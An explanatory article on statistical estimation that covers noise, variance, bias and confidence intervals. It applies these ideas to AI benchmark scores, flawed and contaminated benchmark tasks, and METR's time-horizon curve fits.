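# When measurement noise makes an estimate uninformative: variance, bias and forecasting AI progress from sparse data

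## What are measurement noise, variance and bias?

Statistical estimation means using data to work out a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as the share of a country's adults who have had a vaccine or the skill of an AI system. An estimate can miss the truth because the data contain random error (measurement noise), because another sample would have given a different answer (variance), or because the method tends to err in one direction however much data it uses (bias). These errors need different remedies, and applying the wrong one helps little. Forecasters of AI progress commonly score a series of AI systems on tests, fit a curve to the scores and extend it into the future, so errors in the scores and in the choice of curve both affect the forecast.

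### A test score as an estimate

Suppose a tester gives an AI system 50 chemistry questions and it answers 30 correctly. The tester wants to know the true share of all chemistry questions of this sort that the system would answer correctly. This quantity is the *estimand*. The *estimator* is the rule for calculating a value from the data, which here is to divide the number of correct answers by the number of questions. The resulting value, 60%, is the *estimate*.

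One dataset can be used to estimate several different quantities, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out, so the analyst has to name the estimand before choosing a statistical model. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) adapts a procedure for doing so from guidance on clinical trials. If the 50 questions make up a licensing exam and the tester cares only about that exam, the choice of questions adds no error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) instead treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinitely large population of questions. The example here follows that assumption, which lets a tester draw conclusions about an underlying skill and not just one exam.

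Many AI systems choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Miller writes the score on a question as s = x + ε, where x is the system's average score on that question over many runs and ε is the *measurement noise*, the random deviation from that average on a given run.

Now imagine that the tester repeats the whole exercise many times, with 50 fresh questions each time. The scores would scatter around their own average. The *variance* of the estimator is the average squared distance of its answers from that average, and the *standard error* is the square root of the variance, which brings the scatter back into the units of the score. For n independent questions that a system passes or fails, with a true pass rate p,

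standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 60% and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points, so a score of 53% or 67% would not be unusual for this system. In practice, the tester does not know p and uses the observed score instead.

Noise is only part of this scatter. Miller splits the variance of the average score into the part that comes from the choice of questions and the part that comes from noise in the answers:

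variance of the score = (variance of x across questions + average noise variance)/n.

The split between the two parts determines how much repeated runs help. At one extreme, a system passes the same 60% of questions on every run. At the other, it has a 60% chance of passing each question. With 50 questions, a single run has a standard error of 7 points in both cases. Ten runs of the same questions would not reduce the first system's error, but for the second they would be as good as 500 questions and reduce the error to about 2 points. Real systems lie somewhere in between. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding questions has no such limit, because n divides both parts of the variance.

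### Mean squared error

The *bias* of an estimator is the difference between its average estimate over repeated samples and the true value. Its variance measures how much the estimates scatter around that average, rather than around the true value, so an estimator can have very low variance and still be wrong.

A short calculation joins the two. Let θ be the estimand, T the estimator's answer and m the average of T over repeated samples. The error splits into

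T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ),

and squaring both sides gives

(T − θ)² = (T − m)² + 2(T − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)².

Now take the average over repeated samples. The average of (T − m)² is the variance, by definition. The difference m − θ is the bias, which is a fixed number, so its square stays as it is. The product 2(T − m)(m − θ) averages to zero, because T lies above m as much as below it. What remains is

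mean squared error = variance + bias².

If all the questions are sound, the tester's rule has no bias, and its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) equals the standard error. Suppose instead that a tenth of the questions are flawed, say because the answer key is wrong, and that no system can pass them (real benchmarks do contain flawed questions). The system still passes 60% of the sound questions, which is the figure the tester wants, but its expected score is now 0.9 × 60% = 54%, a downward bias of 6 points. With 50 questions, the standard error is still about 7 points, and the typical error is about 9 points. With 5,000 questions of the same quality, the standard error shrinks to 0.7 points, but the typical error is still just over 6 points, about the same as with 66 sound questions.

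Bias exists only relative to an estimand. If the tester had asked what share of this question pool the system passes, broken questions included, 54% would be the right answer and the bias would be zero.

Some biases fade as a sample grows. *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (Neyman, 1937) gives the example of a standard formula for the variance of a bell-shaped population. Its estimates are too low on average by the true variance divided by the sample size, n, and this error soon becomes negligible. The bias from the broken questions doesn't fade, because they make up a tenth of every new batch. In other estimators, noise in the data itself produces a bias.

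### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

Testers often report a range along with the score. The range is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, as Miller recommends, because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. For 30 correct answers out of 50, the range is about 46% to 74%.

Neyman defined a *confidence interval* by the procedure that produces it, a pair of rules for computing lower and upper limits that enclose the true value with a stated probability, whatever that value is. A statistician who always uses a 99% procedure will be right in about 99% of cases in the long run. Neyman denied that this probability applies to a single computed interval. If the limits are 1 and 2, the true value does not have a 99% probability of lying between them, because it is a fixed number that either lies there or does not. He also required that the data follow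 the probability law the statistician assumed. He warned that conclusions about a population are usually false when they are drawn from a sample that someone selected systematically and not at random.

Many estimators have no convenient formula for the standard error. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed treating the sample as if it were the population in these cases. The *bootstrap* draws n observations at random from the original n, each equally likely on every draw, with replacement (so some appear more than once and others not at all), and recomputes the estimate on the new set. After many rounds, the spread of the recomputed estimates approximates the spread of estimates from fresh samples of the real population. In Efron's simplest example, the observations are all 0 or 1, like passes and failures, and the bootstrap gives the same variance as the formula above with the observed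 score in place of p. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and keeps it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes.

Both methods can fail on small samples even when nothing is biased. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer and colleagues (2025) advise against the 1.96 recipe for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and find that bootstrap intervals also do poorly. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, which combine the data with a *prior*, a statement of what one believed before the measurement. For example, if a system passes all 50 questions on a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap resample also scores 100%. Yet a system with a true pass rate of 94% would pass all 50 about once in 22 attempts.

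Neither method detects a bias that the whole sample shares, because both work from the scatter inside the sample. If a tenth of the questions are broken, about a tenth of every bootstrap resample is broken too, and the recomputed scores cluster around the same wrong value. In the list of results, a failure on a broken question looks the same as a real failure. A larger sample makes the problem worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 50 questions, the 95% interval is wide enough to cover the true score of 60% in roughly five samples out of six. With 5,000, it runs from about 52.6% to 55.4% and almost never covers the true score. The bias is the same size in both cases, but it rises from less than one standard error to more than eight. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, named this effect the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the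 surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same growth relative to the standard error, with the square root of the sample size, for election polls in which willingness to respond is correlated with voting preference and the sampled share of the population stays constant.

Survey estimates of US vaccine uptake in 2021 could be checked against official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's counts of first doses. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May, with margins of error too small to see on a graph. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high.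 A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by the polling firm Ipsos by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4 points, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate at estimating uptake than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. Bradley and colleagues also found that the comparison would hold even if the official counts were off by 5% or 10%.

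*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the operators of one of the surveys, argues that no single number can measure how well a survey suits every purpose, and that for a task such as allocating resources between regions, theirs was worth thousands of responses a week or more. They have a point about comparisons, because a constant bias cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. On the test with broken questions, systems with true pass rates of 60% and 70% would score 54% and 63%, so the gap between them would be wrong by only one point. But in the big vaccine surveys, the bias grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points by May, which distorted the trend as well as the level.

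### Prediction, and the trade between bias and variance

Forecasting adds another source of error, since the forecaster wants to predict a future observation, which will contain noise of its own. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat set out the standard account in a paper on neural networks, and Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, is still a clear place to find the derivation. Let y = g(x) + η, where g(x) is the average outcome at x and η is noise that averages to zero, and let f(x) be the prediction that somebody has fitted to earlier data. Then

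y − f(x) = η + (g(x) − f(x)).

Square this and average, over the new noise and over repeated sets of earlier data. The cross term vanishes, because the new noise averages to zero and has no connection with the earlier data. That leaves the variance of η plus the mean squared error of f(x) as an estimate of g(x), and the second quantity splits in the way already shown:

expected squared prediction error = noise + bias² + variance.

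More data of the same kind reduces the variance, and a statistical model whose curves can come closer to g reduces the bias. Neither reduces the noise in the outcome itself, which Assunção (2026), following a standard textbook, calls irreducible error in *The Bias-Variance-Noise Decomposition*. This noise is irreducible for a single outcome, but a forecaster who predicts the average of ten runs of a test faces a tenth of the noise variance. Measuring the earlier data points repeatedly also helps, because it makes the fitted curve less erratic.

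Choosing a statistical model usually means trading bias against variance. For example, we might measure a quantity that follows the curve 0.2x² at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with independent noise of variance 1 in each measurement. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and cannot bend. A fifth-degree polynomial can pass through all six points exactly. A parabola has the right shape. The table gives the average squared bias and variance of each least-squares fit at the six points, and its typical distance from the true curve at x = 6, one step beyond the data, where the true height is 7.2.

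| Fitted curve | Adjustable numbers | Bias² | Variance | Sum | Typical error at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 |

The straight line has the wrong shape but still predicts better than the polynomial, which has no bias. The polynomial fits the noise as if it were part of the pattern. The resulting error is tolerable within the range of the data, but extrapolating to x = 6 multiplies the measured heights, including their noise, by factors as large as 20.

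Geman and colleagues show the same thing with a hundred noisy points and a spline, a smooth curve with adjustable stiffness. An intermediate stiffness works better than a very stiff spline, which flattens real features of the underlying curve, or a very loose one, which follows individual points too closely. A forecast that ignores the data and is always the same has no variance, but probably has a large bias. They generally advise loosening the statistical model slowly as data accumulate, so that bias and variance both shrink.

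They also concluded that the neural networks of their day were largely inadequate for hard perception problems, because a machine flexible enough to learn almost anything would need far too many examples. This conclusion has held up less well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, described "double descent", in which a network's error on new data can fall a second time as the network grows past the size at which it fits its training data exactly. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, adds that the decomposition never implied a trade-off, since nothing in the algebra forces one term to rise when the other falls. The decomposition still holds, and the trade-off does occur for simple curves fitted to a few points, as the polynomial's error of 30 shows.

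How flexible the curve should be depends on the noise as well as the true shape. In the six-point example, if the noise were half as large, the polynomial would be more accurate than the straight line at the measured points, though still useless at x = 6. If the noise were twice as large, the straight line would give a better forecast at x = 6 than the parabola, with a typical error of 2.6 against 3.6, even though the parabola has the same form as the true curve.

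## How noisy is a single benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare AI systems. Developers usually publish the result as a percentage without a standard error.

### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the part of a score's variance that comes from the choice of questions *data noise*, and the part that comes from varying answers to the same question *prediction noise*. Let D be the variance of the system's average score across questions, and P the variance between runs on a single question, averaged over all questions. For n questions with k runs each,

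variance of the score = (D + P/k)/n.

With one run per question, this formula reduces to Miller's. Extra runs shrink only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below D/n. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for a system that passes half of a 100-question benchmark.

| Share of variance from data noise | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
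| 80% | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

When data noise makes up 80% of the variance, even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by only half a point. Doubling the number of questions would reduce it from 5.0 to 3.5 in every row.

The first column is the same throughout because the variance of a single pass-or-fail answer is p(1 − p), however that variance splits. To find the split, a tester has to run each question more than once. Some testers run the whole benchmark several times and report the scatter of the total scores, but this captures only prediction noise, since the questions never change. Wang faults Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for building its confidence intervals this way. The scatter of a few totals is also a poor measure of prediction noise. In Wang's simulation of five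 runs of a 100-question test, an estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on the five answers to each question.

Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the system's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In one of his examples, a system answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At normal temperature, D is 1/12 and P is 1/6. At temperature zero, the system always gives its likelier answer, so D rises to 1/4 and P falls to zero. The total is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature zero extra runs can't reduce any of it. If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, lowering the temperature to zero also raises the average score from 67% to 75%, which is a bias if the tester wants to know how the system performs at its normal setting. Similarly, in real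 data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. The second student may simply have had easier questions. If both sat the same exam, the ten-point gap is better evidence. A *paired comparison* uses this by taking the difference between two systems' scores on each question and then averaging the differences. With one run per question,

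variance of the difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B)/n,

where the covariance is large if the two systems tend to pass and fail the same questions. An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance and therefore overstates the noise whenever the systems agree about which questions are hard.

Wang measured how much pairing helps by applying it to every pair of systems with available question-level results, more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks and settings. For two systems with similar scores near p, an unpaired comparison has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n. In most benchmarks, the paired variance was about half that, p(1 − p)/n. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of the paired difference between two systems is about the same as the standard error of one system's score.

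Wang explains the halving with a simple statistical model. Each question has a chance u of being passed, the same for both systems. The values of u follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so most lie near 0 or 1. The prediction variance of one system is the average of u(1 − u), which is p(1 − p)/2. The variance of the difference between the two systems' scores is twice that, p(1 − p). Data noise adds nothing to this variance, because a hard question lowers both scores equally. In practice, a question's difficulty differs somewhat between systems, so some data noise remains.

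The table shows how the choice of method affects noise on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. It gives Wang's approximate figures for two typical systems that each pass about half of the problems. "Averaging" means running each problem often enough to remove most of the prediction noise. The last column gives the difference, 1.96 standard errors, that reaches the conventional 5% level of significance.

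| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging reduce noise much more together than either does alone, because pairing removes most of the data noise and averaging removes the prediction noise. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 systems used unpaired intervals of about 7 points on this benchmark, and Wang notes that many of the report's comparisons are not statistically significant by that method.

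In paired comparisons, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data standard error was usually less than half of the prediction standard error. Wang also followed two versions of a system through training from a common starting point, testing them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. There the data standard error was about one-sixth of the prediction standard error. At that ratio, averaging 36 runs per task would shrink the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run size. The versions were indistinguishable in an unpaired analysis. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis, and 3.5 after averaging the results of five consecutive stages of training.

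These results are consistent with the table for a single system, where data noise can easily dominate, because pairing cancels data noise only in the difference between two scores. A forecaster who wants to know when AI systems will solve 90% of all problems of some kind needs the score itself, which still contains that noise. Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, one system has a 60% chance of passing each of 100 true-or-false questions and the other has a 61% chance. Enough runs will show that the second is better, but if each system answered every question many times and gave its most common answer, both would score 100%.

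### Related questions and the smallest detectable difference

All these formulas treat the questions as independent draws. But many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, and a system that misreads the passage may fail them all. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which add the covariances between questions in the same group to the variance. Each group counts as one observation if its scores always agree, and the standard error doesn't change if they are unrelated.

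The correction for clustering can be large. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For the Anthropic systems that Miller analysed, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, 3.05 times the ordinary one of 0.44. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent questions, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. Wang's measurements leave this correction out. That could matter for SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks were selected from a benchmark that covers only 12 software projects.

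Before running a benchmark, a tester can work out the smallest difference it is likely to detect. A true difference of 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only about half the time, because noise will push the observed difference below the threshold as often as above it. To detect a true difference 80% of the time, the usual target, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In Miller's notation, ω² is the data variance of the paired difference, which gives

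smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √((ω² + P_A/k_A + P_B/k_B)/n).

With ω² = 1/9 and no prediction noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. He gets 1/9 by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between two systems whose scores on the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but those assumptions give 1/12, which would require only about 730 questions. With 198 questions, the same ω² of 1/9 and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each system, he finds that ten runs instead of one lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

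By Wang's rule of thumb for single runs, the smallest detectable difference between two systems that score around 50% is about 6 points on a benchmark of 500 questions and about 22 points on one with 41.

### A score of 97.6% on 41 problems

When OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, it claimed a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems that can take specialists days to solve. OpenAI's table, as reproduced by the software vendor Vellum, gives the score as 97.6%. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, says on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that the current version has 43 problems, two of them public, and that it scores systems on the 41 private ones unless it states otherwise. A score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41 (42 out of 43 would round to 97.7%).

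For a score of 40 out of 41, the usual method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 92.8% to 102.3%. The upper limit is impossible, and the lower limit is too high. Wang considers the method safe only above about 100 questions. An exact binomial interval avoids these problems because it contains only the true pass rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. A system with a true pass rate of 87.1% would solve 40 or more of the 41 problems only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 99.9% would miss at least one only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from 87.1% to 99.9%, extending much further below the score than above it.

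This interval makes sense as an estimate of Astra's pass rate on all the problems that mathematicians might have written to the same specification, provided that the 41 they did write resemble a random sample. If we only care about these 41 problems, there is no data noise, and the only uncertainty is how Astra's score would vary between runs, which we can't tell from a single run. Astra might solve the same 40 problems every time, in which case its average score is exactly 97.6%. Or it might have a 97.6% chance of solving each problem, in which case the standard error is 2.4 points and it would solve all 41 in about 36% of runs.

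Comparisons on so few problems are weak even with pairing. In the same table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%, or 36 of 41 problems. A *sign test* uses only the problems on which two systems differ and gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. At best for Astra, it solved four problems that Fable 5.1 missed and missed none that Fable 5.1 solved. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so even then the lead of almost ten points is not significant. Astra's lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores 73.2%, or 30 problems, is significant, with a probability below 1%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that, on an older version with 48 private problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had set a record of 13% by a single problem, and called the lead "not statistically significant".

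When systems solve some of a benchmark's problems and fail others, scores on a set of only 41 problems have wide uncertainty intervals, even if the problems are too hard for anyone to guess the answers. Wang does grant that a single solution to an important open problem would be convincing by itself.

### Flawed questions

An interval of this kind reflects chance in which questions were drawn, but not errors in the questions themselves. In June 2026, Epoch AI released the current version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 of the 350 problems in the old version and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

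Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's summary of the update, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings mostly unchanged. The errors had therefore biased the scores downward, much as the broken questions did in the earlier chemistry example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had been denied credit for two of 48 problems, one because of a faulty grader and the other because of a faulty problem statement, which together lowered its score by about 4 percentage points. One remaining flawed problem among the current 41 could account for Astra's entire shortfall from 100%.

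SWE-bench Verified had biases in both directions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the gain. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 system did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The audit found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention, and the other 7 had miscellaneous flaws.

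The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because they were troublesome. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A system that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. That is only 2.7 points above 80.9%, so progress would appear to stall even if systems kept improving.

But some systems solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its written reasoning drew on release notes that described the feature the hidden tests required. To look for such contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three systems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks, which indicates that they had seen those tasks in training. This biases scores upward by an unknown amount. The net bias could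 be positive or negative, and it may vary between systems with their training data, in which case it doesn't cancel in a comparison or a trend.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of all 731), and human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two audits differ less than these figures suggest, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are so lenient that they accept incomplete solutions.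 The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark mainly in that category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks, about 30% of the total, had been impossible to pass, no system could have scored above about 70%. Systems must therefore have passed many of them, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original code. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks has a standard error of only about 1.5 points. Almost all the doubt about what the score measures comes from the 200 to 249 broken tasks, and running the benchmark again would not reduce that doubt.

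## How is an AI system's time horizon estimated, and how much depends on the statistical model?

A percentage score means little outside its own benchmark, so METR, a research non-profit, compares AI systems with people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI system takes. METR estimates the horizon from a curve fitted to the system's passes and failures, so the result depends on the choice of curve as well as the choice of tasks.

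### Tasks, human times and runs

METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 in Time Horizon 1.1. The suite has 66 single-step tasks that take a person seconds, 157 software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and 5 machine learning research tasks, each rated at 8 hours. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). A longer one is to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times as fast (8 hours). The analyses below use these 228 tasks or their predecessors, although METR has since published other evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

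METR measures how long a task takes humans by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours. When METR has no valid time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is the case for 29% of tasks. METR's analysis treats all these times as exact. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for their uncertainty widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%.

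Each AI system attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current number as six. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

An AI system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an average success rate of 50% on tasks that take humans two hours. This is an average over tasks as well as runs, so it refers to some population of tasks, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian make the population explicit by defining a success curve as the average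 chance of success over all tasks in the population with a given human time. They define the horizon at a given success rate as the human time at which the curve reaches that rate.

### The success curve

METR assumes that the success curve is *logistic*, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. For a task with human time t,

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

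The fit estimates two numbers for each AI system. The first, h, is the 50% horizon, because the bracket is zero when t = h and σ(0) = ½. The second, β, is the slope, which sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

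horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For p = 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4. A system with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 2 hours × 1/4, or 30 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the factor is (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.1, and the 80% horizon is 12 minutes. The table shows both curves.

| Human time of task | Predicted success, slope 1 | Predicted success, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
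| 1 minute | 99% | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 91% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 30% |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.8. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. With a slope of 1, it would be h/99, or a little over a minute for the system in the table. Measuring it would take many very short tasks, almost none of them broken.

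The method resembles *item response theory*, the statistics behind many school and university exams. Item response theory uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. Kwa and colleagues instead set difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time, which puts ability on a scale of minutes and hours. This also lets them fit each AI system separately, so a new system's results never change an older system's horizon. However, it assumes that human time is a good measure of difficulty for an AI system.

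### Weights and the bootstrap

The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and a system that can do one task in a family can often do the others. To stop large families from dominating, METR gives each task in a family of size n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks. The fit picks the h and β that maximise the weighted log-likelihood,

sum over tasks of w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)),

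where w is the task's weight, S is the share of runs that passed and p is the success rate that the curve predicts.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap of 10,000 rounds. Each round resamples task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task. Resampling by family accounts for the similarity between tasks in the same family, much as clustered standard errors do for questions about the same passage.

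For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, so a new set of tasks could change the estimate far more than new runs of the same tasks. When METR ran the older suite on different testing software, the horizon of Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes (interval 104 to 1,285) to 270, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 122 (interval 56 to 247) to 164. Since all the systems face the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises every horizon together, and Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single horizon.

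The bootstrap fits the same kind of curve to every resample, so its interval leaves out any error from the choice of curve.

### Failures on very short tasks

In March 2026 Alexander Barry examined this omission in a research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the data did little to constrain the far end of Opus 4.6's curve.

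In one experiment, Barry changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success and fitted the curve again. The system's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

The log-likelihood penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. If the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, the penalty for a failure is 0.7 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.5). If it predicts 99.9%, the penalty is 6.9, ten times as much. Suppose that a system passes 90% of its runs on some very easy tasks. A curve that predicts 99.9% for them has an average penalty of 0.69 per run, no better than a curve that predicts 50%. A few odd failures on easy tasks can therefore lower the fitted curve's predictions for easy tasks, and a logistic curve can only do this by becoming shallower everywhere.

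The shallower curve also gives Opus 4.6 a longer 50% horizon. From Barry's figures, the slope was about 0.6 with the real data and at least 0.9 with the altered data. The two curves cross at around five hours, where both predict a success rate of about 62%. On longer tasks the steeper curve is lower, so it reaches 50% at 9 hours, while the shallower one reaches it at 12. The suite has few tasks of 10 to 50 hours, so there are few failures at that end to hold the curve down. Other systems' 50% horizons barely changed in the same experiment, because they were further from the suite's longest tasks.

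The 80% horizon moved the other way, rising from a little over one hour to more than two. So when odd failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, they bias a very strong system's 50% horizon upwards and its 80% horizon downwards.

### Other curves

Barry tried about ten alternatives that are less sensitive to such failures. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that a system always has at least a 0.5% chance of failing. Another replaces the logistic with a Cauchy curve, which has much thicker tails. Five units to the easy side of the midpoint, the logistic predicts failure in 0.7% of runs and the Cauchy curve in 6.3%. A third uses a Weibull curve, borrowed from the study of survival times, in which failure becomes more likely the longer the task goes on. Some minimise squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, which limits how much any single unexpected result can affect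 the fit. Others smooth the observed success rates without assuming a formula.

For Opus 4.6, estimates from different statistical models differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives gave a 50% horizon lower than METR's curve did, by up to 35%, and many gave a higher 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Estimates for other systems generally changed less.

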